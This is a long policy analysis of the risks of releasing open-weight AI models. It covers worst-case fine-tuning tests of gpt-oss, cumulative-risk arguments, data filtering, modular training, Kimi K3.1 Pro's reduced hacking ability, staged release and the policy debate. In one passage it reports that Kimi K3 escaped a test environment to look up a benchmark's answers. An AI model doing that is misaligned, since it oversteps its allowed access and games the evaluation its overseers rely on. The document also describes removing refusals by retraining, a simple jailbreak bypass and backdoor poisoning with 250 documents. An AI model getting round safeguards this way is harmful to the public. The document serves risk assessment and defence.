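The strongest open weights now come mostly from China, so American firms learn from them too. Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, describes how Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model itself and then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Thinking Machines could do this legally, unlike the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses. Sequoia also believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products.

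A lab gains far more from the weights of a stronger model than from those of a weaker one. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn some design ideas from Kimi K3, but they have little reason to train on the outputs of a weaker model. Chinese open weights therefore mainly help America's smaller labs catch up with its largest ones. If Anthropic published Fable 5.2's weights, those smaller labs would gain much more, but so would every lab in China.

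## How a developer can estimate the danger before release

A developer can't recall weights once it publishes them, so it has to estimate the danger beforehand. Many developers do this by sending the finished model dangerous requests and counting how often it refuses. This test makes sense for a closed model, because customers use the model in that form. People who download weights can modify the model before using it, so the original's refusal rate is weak evidence of how an attacker's version will behave.

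OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how much retraining can change a model's score. Human experts score about 20% on a test that requires long answers to questions about creating biological threats. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI published scores roughly zero because it refuses to answer, but after OpenAI retrained it, it scored higher than the experts.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measured how dangerous it had become. OpenAI calls this worst-case fine-tuning "malicious fine-tuning". It published the experiment alongside the model in August 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

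OpenAI imagined a capable attacker who understands reinforcement learning, can gather specialist training data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI then took the role of this attacker, using its own best training methods.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on hard science questions. They then made two specialised versions, one trained on biology with a web browser and the other on hacking contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. They did not try to improve the model at AI research, a third area of risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought it was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little more training.

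OpenAI compared the biology version with o3, its closed reasoning model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1 (the May 2025 update), Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | gpt-oss one point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 54% | o3 better | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
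| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | o3 better | Level with all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | o3 better | Clearly better than all three |

On the protocol questions, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%, while always choosing the experts' most common answer would score 80%. The retrained model beat the experts on the long answers but did worse than they did at finding mistakes in protocols, even though OpenAI had given it extra training for that task. On four more biology tests run by SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a browser.

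Training for hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level contests rose slightly, possibly by chance, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model, including o3, could complete any of them without hints. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison but expected that a security professional could complete all five networks and most of the contests.

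The hacking version mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on an approach that was working. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional contests. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably set off alarms.

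### From the results to the decision

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High", the level at which it considers a model's help with severe harm significant. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one model that people could already download did about as well as the retrained gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but not much.

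The comparison probably overstated the danger that gpt-oss added. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss but not the three rival models, which would presumably have scored higher if they had been retrained too.

Open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have since far surpassed all these models. The results are still good evidence about gpt-oss, but a developer can't use them to show that a model released today is safe.

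The argument about o3 would also have failed for a frontier model even in 2025. In July of that year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If it had retrained its best closed model instead of gpt-oss, the result would presumably have been at least as dangerous as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI passed its own test partly because it chose to release a weaker model than the ones it kept closed.

### Justifying each release by the last

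OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then compared Meta's 32-billion-weight programming model with three others, including gpt-oss, and concluded that the new model added no serious risk to what was already available. In July 2026, Thinking Machines published Inkling, which has 975 billion weights. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* defends the release partly on the grounds that people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in dangerous subjects.

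This is a good argument for any single release that adds nothing. The trouble starts when each release adds a little, because the new model then becomes the baseline for the next one. Suppose attackers succeed 1 time in 1,000 with today's best open model, and developers approve any release that raises this chance by no more than a fifth. After ten such releases, the chance is about 6 in 1,000. After twenty, it is about 38 in 1,000, or 1 in 26:

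0.001 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 0.038

If one of these releases came out every month, the 38-fold increase would take less than two years. Nobody would approve an increase that large in a single release, but each developer could show that its own model made little difference.

OpenAI saw the problem and warned other developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Otherwise, a series of releases could each add little risk but together take open models to High. Developers could guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2025, which would show the total increase.

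Comparing each model only with the latest models also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If one lab publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every other lab can truthfully report that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk. Careful testing by most labs therefore can't keep the total risk down if one lab skips it.

Two models with the same test scores may also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. A model that needs only one graphics chip could add a lot of risk even if a model that needs thirty already has the same score. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, and concluded that they would not.

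### What the tests can miss

An attacker may get more out of a model than its testers did. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were fairly small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and that its agents had only basic tools. An attacker could also train the model on the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Further training made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking but barely helped gpt-oss. The difference may come from the trainers' skill, their computing power or the models themselves, and a developer can't be sure beforehand how much further training would improve its own model.

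Fine-tuning is also only one of the changes that can weaken a model's safety. Casper and colleagues list others, including merging two models, cutting out parts of the network and storing the weights at lower precision. Most research on how well safeguards survive such changes covers only fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also cite work in which longer reasoning and training on a few examples raised a model well above its advertised ability.

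The tests are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and they can overstate or understate the danger. A model that writes good answers may be little help in the lab, as Hong and colleagues' trial suggested, or a skilled user may get more from it than a test of the model alone would show.

A good test result is less informative than a bad one. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Krueger and adds that, in the same month, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least watch how people used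 the model after release, which a developer of open weights can't do.

These tests miss some dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which a test of the open model's own abilities would not reveal. Loss of control also gets little attention. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. That is a weak reason, because there has been little opportunity to collect such evidence.

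### Who judges the result

OpenAI wanted to publish the model, and it also chose the hypothetical attacker's budget, most of the tests, the rival models and the level that counts as High. SecureBio ran some of the tests, and OpenAI published enough detail for others to criticise. OpenAI also took advice from outside groups, including METR, but made the decision itself.

A developer's estimate of the danger can depend heavily on its assumptions about attackers. In its report, Meta assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in building language models, so it didn't retrain its model to be dangerous, though it plans to in future assessments. But an attacker without that expertise could download a version that an expert has already altered.

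Testing models as shipped also made the comparison harder to interpret. Meta gave each model ten attempts at 40 professional hacking challenges. Its own model solved 10, gpt-oss solved 11, Qwen3-Coder 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 7. But gpt-oss solved none of the hardest ones, and Meta noticed that it sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack. Meta thinks these "soft refusals" may have lowered its score, although OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's own hacking tests. If Meta is right, gpt-oss was more capable than its score suggested, which would have made Meta's model seem slightly riskier by comparison. Similar refusals by Meta's model would have made it seem safer.

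### Proposals for better assessments

An outside auditor who doesn't share the developer's stake in the result could repeat the worst-case test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) recommends full-access audits, in which the auditor gets the weights and can modify them. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers can't tell what the model would do after retraining. The institute considers these audits one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with careful selection of the training data.

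An audit is a stronger check if a bad result can stop the release. Before Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights, four outside organisations tested the model: Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Their tests covered general misuse, vulnerable users, dangerous science and hacking, and signs that the model might deceive or sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none found abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open models. But Thinking Machines made the release decision itself and published no scores, so readers can't check how close the decision was.

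Zhang's proposal, written as a master's project at Tsinghua University, deals with the choice of attacker. Developers would describe the people they are worried about before testing, using six attributes:

- technical skill
- knowledge of the dangerous subject
- organisation
- equipment and infrastructure
- money
- time

Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason, so that nobody can change the question after seeing the results. OpenAI's test specified the attacker's technical skill and budget but set no deadline, and an attacker with three years could wait for better tools. Describing the attacker in advance would at least have made it clear that the result of Meta's test didn't apply to experts. Zhang doesn't try to settle how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could describe the same attacker, get the same result and still make opposite decisions.

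In their November 2026 framework for that decision, Tse and colleagues consider tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't screen users or respond to misuse. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the same High threshold it uses for closed models. Under Tse and colleagues' rule, a model just below High could be acceptable as a closed product but too dangerous to release as open weights.

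One framework bases its threshold on who could use the model, where it would run, what it could do after modification and how well society could cope. Developers then put the model in one of three zones. They can publish the weights in the green zone, limit or phase the release in the yellow zone, for example by starting with approved researchers, and suspend the release in the red zone. Özcan and colleagues similarly want to base the degree of openness on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

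Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again after any significant change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. These tests, and the regular reviews of cumulative risk that they recommend, would catch some of the risk from small steps. But Tse and colleagues leave the final threshold to an overall judgement, so a developer that wants to publish could decide that society is ready.

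Even with better rules, testers would face unsolved technical problems. Casper and colleagues point out that the results of hostile fine-tuning depend on the training data and on settings such as how much each step changes the weights, so a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. Testing every combination is impractical, and researchers don't yet know which attacks they can skip. There is no standard set of tests, so results from different developers are hard to compare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

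These tests are still useful. OpenAI's experiment showed the risks of gpt-oss far better than counting refusals would have, and a model that helps with a weapon after modest retraining clearly shouldn't be released as open weights. But a pass shows only that one team, with one budget and one set of methods, failed to make the model dangerous.

### Which developers have run such tests

Very few developers have reported testing what their open-weight models can do after tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. They found a published test of this kind for gpt-oss but none for the other nine, which included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Some of those developers may have run tests without reporting them.

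The three American releases below have published accounts of their testing, and only OpenAI's covers both kinds of retraining and gives results.

| Model | Retrained to stop refusing | Retrained to be more capable at something dangerous | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes, biology and hacking | Yes |
| Meta's Code World Model | No | No | Yes, for the model as shipped |
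| Inkling | Yes | None described | No |

Thinking Machines went further than Meta by removing refusals from Inkling and testing it on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. It reports that the altered versions gave no help beyond what existing open models already provide. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) repeats that conclusion in a few paragraphs, without the results. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than those American labs usually publish. The conclusion is plausible, because Inkling scored below GLM-5.2 on most of the card's general tests, but outsiders can't verify it from what the card includes.

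The developers of the strongest Chinese open models have disclosed less about tests that involve hostile retraining. Z.ai first asked approved security partners to evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more widely, and released the weights last. Tse and colleagues offer this as a model of gradual release, but their account includes no hostile retraining. The most detailed public evidence on Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from the joint British and American assessment, which tested the model as Moonshot hosted it. Moonshot has also run its own cyber test.

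Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, is the newest large release. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports Amazon's figures for coding ability, speed and cost, and the hardware needed to run it, but mentions no safety test. This is not evidence that Amazon skipped one, because a newspaper could easily leave it out of a launch story.

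## Ways to make a release less dangerous

Only protections inside the weights survive a release, because anyone running a copy can leave out everything else. Trained refusals are inside the weights, but people can easily remove them. A developer can still make the model worse at dangerous tasks before publishing it, or change when it releases the weights and who gets them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

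Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before a model trains on it. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it trains on billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Many developers add a shorter stage, called mid-training or annealing, that concentrates on science, code and other high-quality material. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason. Filtering has to cover every stage, since a model can learn in mid-training what its developer kept out of pretraining.

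Refusal training comes late in a model's development and changes little of what the model has already learned. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus will usually answer it after a small amount of further training. If the model never learned the answer, someone has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software removed every pretraining document that contained two or more terms linked to biological threats, or 8.42% of the total. In the annealing stage, the software removed all such documents for one version (9.36%). For another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those that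 seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training needed.

The researchers then asked the models harmless questions on subjects close to biological weapons. They dropped questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. (On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.) The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they couldn't compare the options. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

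O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose protections were added after their original training. The best of those added protections was circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up.

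| What someone does to the model | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further on threat-related biology | Fails | Holds |
| Trains it further on ordinary encyclopedia text | Fails | Holds |
| Gives it a document containing the answer | Holds | Fails |
| Combines further training with the document | Fails | Fails |

The third row matters for any model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could read it themselves. That is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is less convincing for a strong reasoning model, which could explain the document to a novice and help when something goes wrong.

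### How much protection that is

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps isn't very much. The attacks used about one 1,800th as much text as the original training, and each took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 of rented computing. The text is the expensive part. Its makers spent more than $200,000 on the harmless collection and the tests that go with it, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting the text would stop most amateurs but not a government, and any group that restored the knowledge could publish the result for everyone else.

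The models were also far weaker than frontier models and had not been trained to hold a conversation or to reason. Results on larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and complain that developers rarely say how much data they removed. They think filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics within them. It also does little to prevent tendencies, such as producing abuse, that a model can learn without precise knowledge.

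Mistakes in filtering are expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't work better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering also removes some knowledge that legitimate biologists need. To check that the models retained harmless biology, the researchers used school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. A vaccine researcher would presumably find the filtered models much less useful.

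### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the version it published, it removed both and kept the general programming data.

It then compared the two versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to take control. The scores below cover this test and ExploitBench, which uses Chrome flaws. They come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and from Moonshot's score table as printed in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena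 开源模型榜*. K3's ExploitBench score comes instead from the British and American institutes and may not be strictly comparable.

| Model | Moonshot's own test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 85.7% | Not given |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 33.3% | 32% |
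| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Not given | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Not given | 100% |

The new training raised Moonshot's score by 57.2 points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The published model fails on 19% of the flaws, compared with 9.5% without the filtering. An attacker with several flaws to choose from would hardly notice the difference. The effect may be small partly because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and kept whatever K3 had already learned.

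Moonshot told The Indian Express and others that it doesn't want to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its standard is that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But criminals can't run those closed models without safeguards, so the marginal risk depends on how K3.1 Pro compares with the open models they could already download. K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 by 20 points on ExploitBench. DeepSeek's model did better on Moonshot's own test, so it is unclear whether K3.1 Pro was the best open model for hacking when it came out, but it was certainly close.

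The weights appeared on 4 November, as promised. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because Moonshot has published neither its test nor the unfiltered version, but they have run other tests. Agent Arena, which scores models on how real users' sessions go, ranked K3.1 Pro first among open models and 13th overall. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple bypass. The refusals therefore add very little to the filtering.

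Moonshot still deserves some credit for publishing a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard, which few developers have done. Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

An exploit is software, and finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug, so a developer that removed everything useful to a hacker from its model would also have to remove a lot of the ordinary programming ability that many customers want. Leaving out advanced virology would hurt the developer much less, because it is a small share of most customers' work.

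Hacking skill is also easier to get back. A computer can check whether an attack on a test program worked, so a model can improve through trial and error, as GLM-5.3 did in post-training. Software can't check a laboratory procedure this way, so a model depends more on what people have written down. Details of newly disclosed flaws are public, so a model with a search tool can look up ones missing from its training data.

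Filtering training data affects biological and hacking risks differently, but only in degree. A model trained without virology can still reason, and Anthropic found that distillation could pass on dangerous biological ability even when the copied text contained little biology. Filtering probably makes a biological attack noticeably harder for an amateur. For hacking, the best public evidence is Moonshot's figure of one-sixth.

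### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have built several methods to suppress a dangerous ability in a model that has already been trained, but in 2025 hostile fine-tuning could still undo them in minutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One of these methods, circuit breaking, fails even when the new training has nothing to do with biology, so a company adapting a model for customer service could remove the protection by accident. Circuit breaking is more useful combined with filtering, because the two together withstood more kinds of attack than either did alone.

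Modular training puts the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method of this kind, GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. It works like this:

1. The developer adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject, such as virology.
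2. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it. The rest of the model learns from it only some of the time.
3. When it trains on general text, the rest of the model always learns. Now and then a sensitive module is switched on too, so that the model works with or without it.
4. After training, the developer deletes the virology modules, and most of the knowledge goes with them.

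With four sensitive subjects, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. With ordinary filtering, each version would need its own run.

The researchers measured how much knowledge remained using a figure they call the compute ratio. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. This overstates how much virology the model still knows, because much of predicting any scientific text is knowing English. In a first experiment on children's stories, deleting a topic's module gave a ratio of 0.61 for that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on it. Topics they kept stayed around 0.95.

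The researchers then trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the sensitive subjects. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as filtering its data out of training. When half of the training data had no subject labels, deletion worked better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 against 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology text into the whole model, whereas under GRAM much of what the model learns from that text seems to end up in the virology module.

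Both methods worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At larger sizes, the model without virology fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, and additional training recovered less of the gap. This is encouraging for larger models, but Roland and colleagues add that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

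The tampering test was mild. It used about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker to recover some of the ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also about 560 times larger than their biggest model, and nobody knows yet whether the separation survives the reinforcement learning that makes a reasoning model. For cybersecurity, Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicts research papers, which is weak evidence of whether it can break into a computer.

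A developer that filters out virology has no virology model to sell to drug companies unless it pays for a second training run. With GRAM, it could publish the version without the modules and keep the complete one for vetted customers. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei named this research as a possible way to make open weights safer. But according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

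*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a related method for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. The method adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them and deletes them before release. If it works on large models, developers could apply it without restarting pretraining.

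These methods do little about loss of control, because removing a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't change what it tries to do. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The methods also keep little from rival labs, which mostly want the general reasoning ability that the developer leaves in.

### Waiting and warning

A developer can also leave the model alone and change how it releases it.

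| Choice | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting until the model is behind the frontier | Cyberattacks; help to the leading rivals | Biological risk; help to labs further back |
| Warning defenders first | Cyberattacks | Biological risk, loss of control, help to rivals |
| Releasing only smaller versions | All the dangers, for a while | Whatever the small models can do |
| Tiered access | Misuse in the subjects held back | Loss of control; most of the help to rivals |
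| Supervised access for researchers | Nearly all of the added danger | Theft and leaks |

Delaying a release reduces risk most once better open models are available, because the marginal risk is then close to zero. But the release also gives honest users little that they couldn't already download, so a developer that wants its model widely used won't wait that long.

Moonshot's three-month wait is much shorter, and its rule sets no upper limit on capability. If closed models learn to take over well-defended networks, Moonshot could release an open model with the same ability three months later and still comply. A country can also do little in three months to prepare for a new disease.

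Warning defenders before release gives them time to prepare while the developer still controls the model. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June, after the US government asked it to delay the wider release. Developers of open-weight models have given defenders only two weeks for GLM-5.3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Both periods are shorter than the 19 days that Firefox users typically waited for a fix.

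Hosting the model on its own servers before releasing the weights also lets a developer watch what people do with it and cancel the release if staff see something alarming. They probably won't see the most dangerous users, who have every reason to wait for the weights. For problems found after publication, the UK AI Security Institute recommends stopping downloads and offering a safer replacement, which slows the spread of the flawed version but doesn't end it.

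### Smaller versions and tiered access

Keeping the largest model closed and releasing only smaller ones delays the spread of dangerous abilities and gives rivals a weaker model to build on or copy. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of their large ones, which passes on some of the ability they are trying to hold back.

Tiered access means giving some people a more capable version of the model than others, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. For an open release, the dangerous ability has to be missing from the public version, so this approach depends on filtering or modular training working well. It suits biology, where relatively few people need the missing ability. But a public version without hacking ability would be worse at programming, and would leave small companies without the help that Hugging Face got from open models when it was hacked.

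Özcan and colleagues propose such tiers for whole models. They want government safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods, since each company now sets its own. In 2025, around the time Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because of the weapons risk, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure doesn't show that R1 was as useful for weapons, but a tier protects people only if other developers follow it too.

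### Supervised access for researchers

A developer can let safety researchers retrain and study a model on the developer's computers. The researchers send in their code and get back the results, but the weights stay on those computers. This preserves most of the research benefit of a release while giving criminals and rival labs almost nothing.

Letting researchers download the weights is riskier, even if each of them is careful. Suppose 50 institutions hold copies and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is

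1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and one leak is enough to make the model public. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines avoids most of this, although a researcher could still misuse the access.

Under supervised access, the developer also chooses the researchers, and it may prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it. It can see their experiments before they publish. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, as funding agencies do for telescopes, but it would need the developer's cooperation. Supervised access doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines, or a company that doesn't want to lose access to its model in a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

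## The case for release, and what governments have done

Most people who download open-weight models want cheap, private software that nobody can take away from them. Whether a frontier release is worth the danger depends partly on how much it adds to what these users already have and partly on whether withholding it would keep dangerous models out of circulation.

### What users gain

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a group of technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories that day. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full text.

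The signatories argue that companies should be able to choose a model of the right size and price for each job, keeping frontier models for frontier problems. Published weights lower the price because any business with servers can sell access to the same model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. This is a good argument for capable open models in general, but a much weaker one for publishing the largest models, since most jobs don't need them.

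Privacy is a stronger reason to want the weights themselves. A law firm that uses a closed model has to trust the developer's promises about how it handles clients' documents. If the firm runs a copy on its own computers, it doesn't have to send the documents to anyone. Ben Brooks calls such promises "parchment guarantees" in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

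Customers also want a model that nobody can switch off, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed why. The order behind the suspension targeted foreign users, so governments outside the United States have a particular reason to avoid depending on American servers.

Brooks adds that auditors with the weights can look for concealed faults, such as a habit of inserting weaknesses into code. This works only up to a point. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and considers it difficult or impossible to verify that a downloaded model has none. (Safety research and defence against hackers benefit from open weights too.)

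### The danger of concentrated power

The most serious argument for release concerns who will hold power if AI ends up doing much of the world's work. Whoever runs a closed model can read what passes through it, decide which tasks it refuses, and change its behaviour for every customer at once. If three companies supply the models that newspapers, courts and ministries rely on, a government that wants to control those institutions only has to pressure those companies.

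Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, takes this worry seriously. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that they could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" (farmers who owned their land) or "corporate serfs". Brooks similarly warns of "digital feudalism", in which people rent their tools from a handful of firms. Alexander thinks there are ways to stay free without open weights, but fewer and harder ones. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but thinks their defenders deserve the chance to try.

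In August 2025, Brooks objected that OpenAI and Meta seemed to be falling into a habit of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. He wants release to be the default, with restrictions only where good evidence shows a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He would accept mandatory outside testing before release, with the findings going to government institutes. At the time, he judged that even the best models gave criminals only negligible help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports that judgment for biology, but it no longer holds for hacking, so by Brooks's own standard the case for restrictions is stronger than when he wrote.

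The benefits of a release, like its risks, depend on what it adds to the open models already available. A hospital that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines has most of the privacy and independence it wanted, and a better open model would modestly improve quality. A release may add more as a check on concentrated power. If AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive, a model several months old would do little to offset the newest one. But the models that could help one group dominate everyone else are also the most dangerous in criminals' hands.

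Publishing weights also doesn't spread computing power. A company with 100,000 chips could run about 4,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, while most people couldn't run one. Users of an open model still depend on somebody to publish the next version, and Brooks concedes that only firms with other sources of income may be willing to do that, perhaps only for a time. Release therefore guards against being cut off or spied on much better than it guards against a company or state with far more machines.

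### Who would profit

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. As Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune, wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips, because every copy needs chips no matter who trained the model. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes its models' weights, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

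Microsoft, which organised the letter, rents out computers on which customers run such models. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz were amused that Microsoft and Nvidia warned about dependence on a single supplier while keeping Windows and Nvidia's own software closed. Both companies benefit when the models that run on their products are cheap.

Google and OpenAI, which earn their money from closed models, also signed, though a little later than the rest. Mowshowitz thinks this suggests that signing required no sacrifice. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic would gain if its cheapest competitors disappeared, so both camps have money at stake.

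### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in the statement published by Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open weights, and proposed three other measures. The table compares his positions with what the US government has done.

| Amodei's position | His reason | US action |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on American companies using Chinese open models | The people who would misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses | No general ban as of mid-October |
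| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling | China can't build stronger models than the US without American chips | A rule on remote use of chips took effect on 19 November |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | It partly makes up for China's shortage of chips | Public accusations and warnings, but no comprehensive policy by mid-October |
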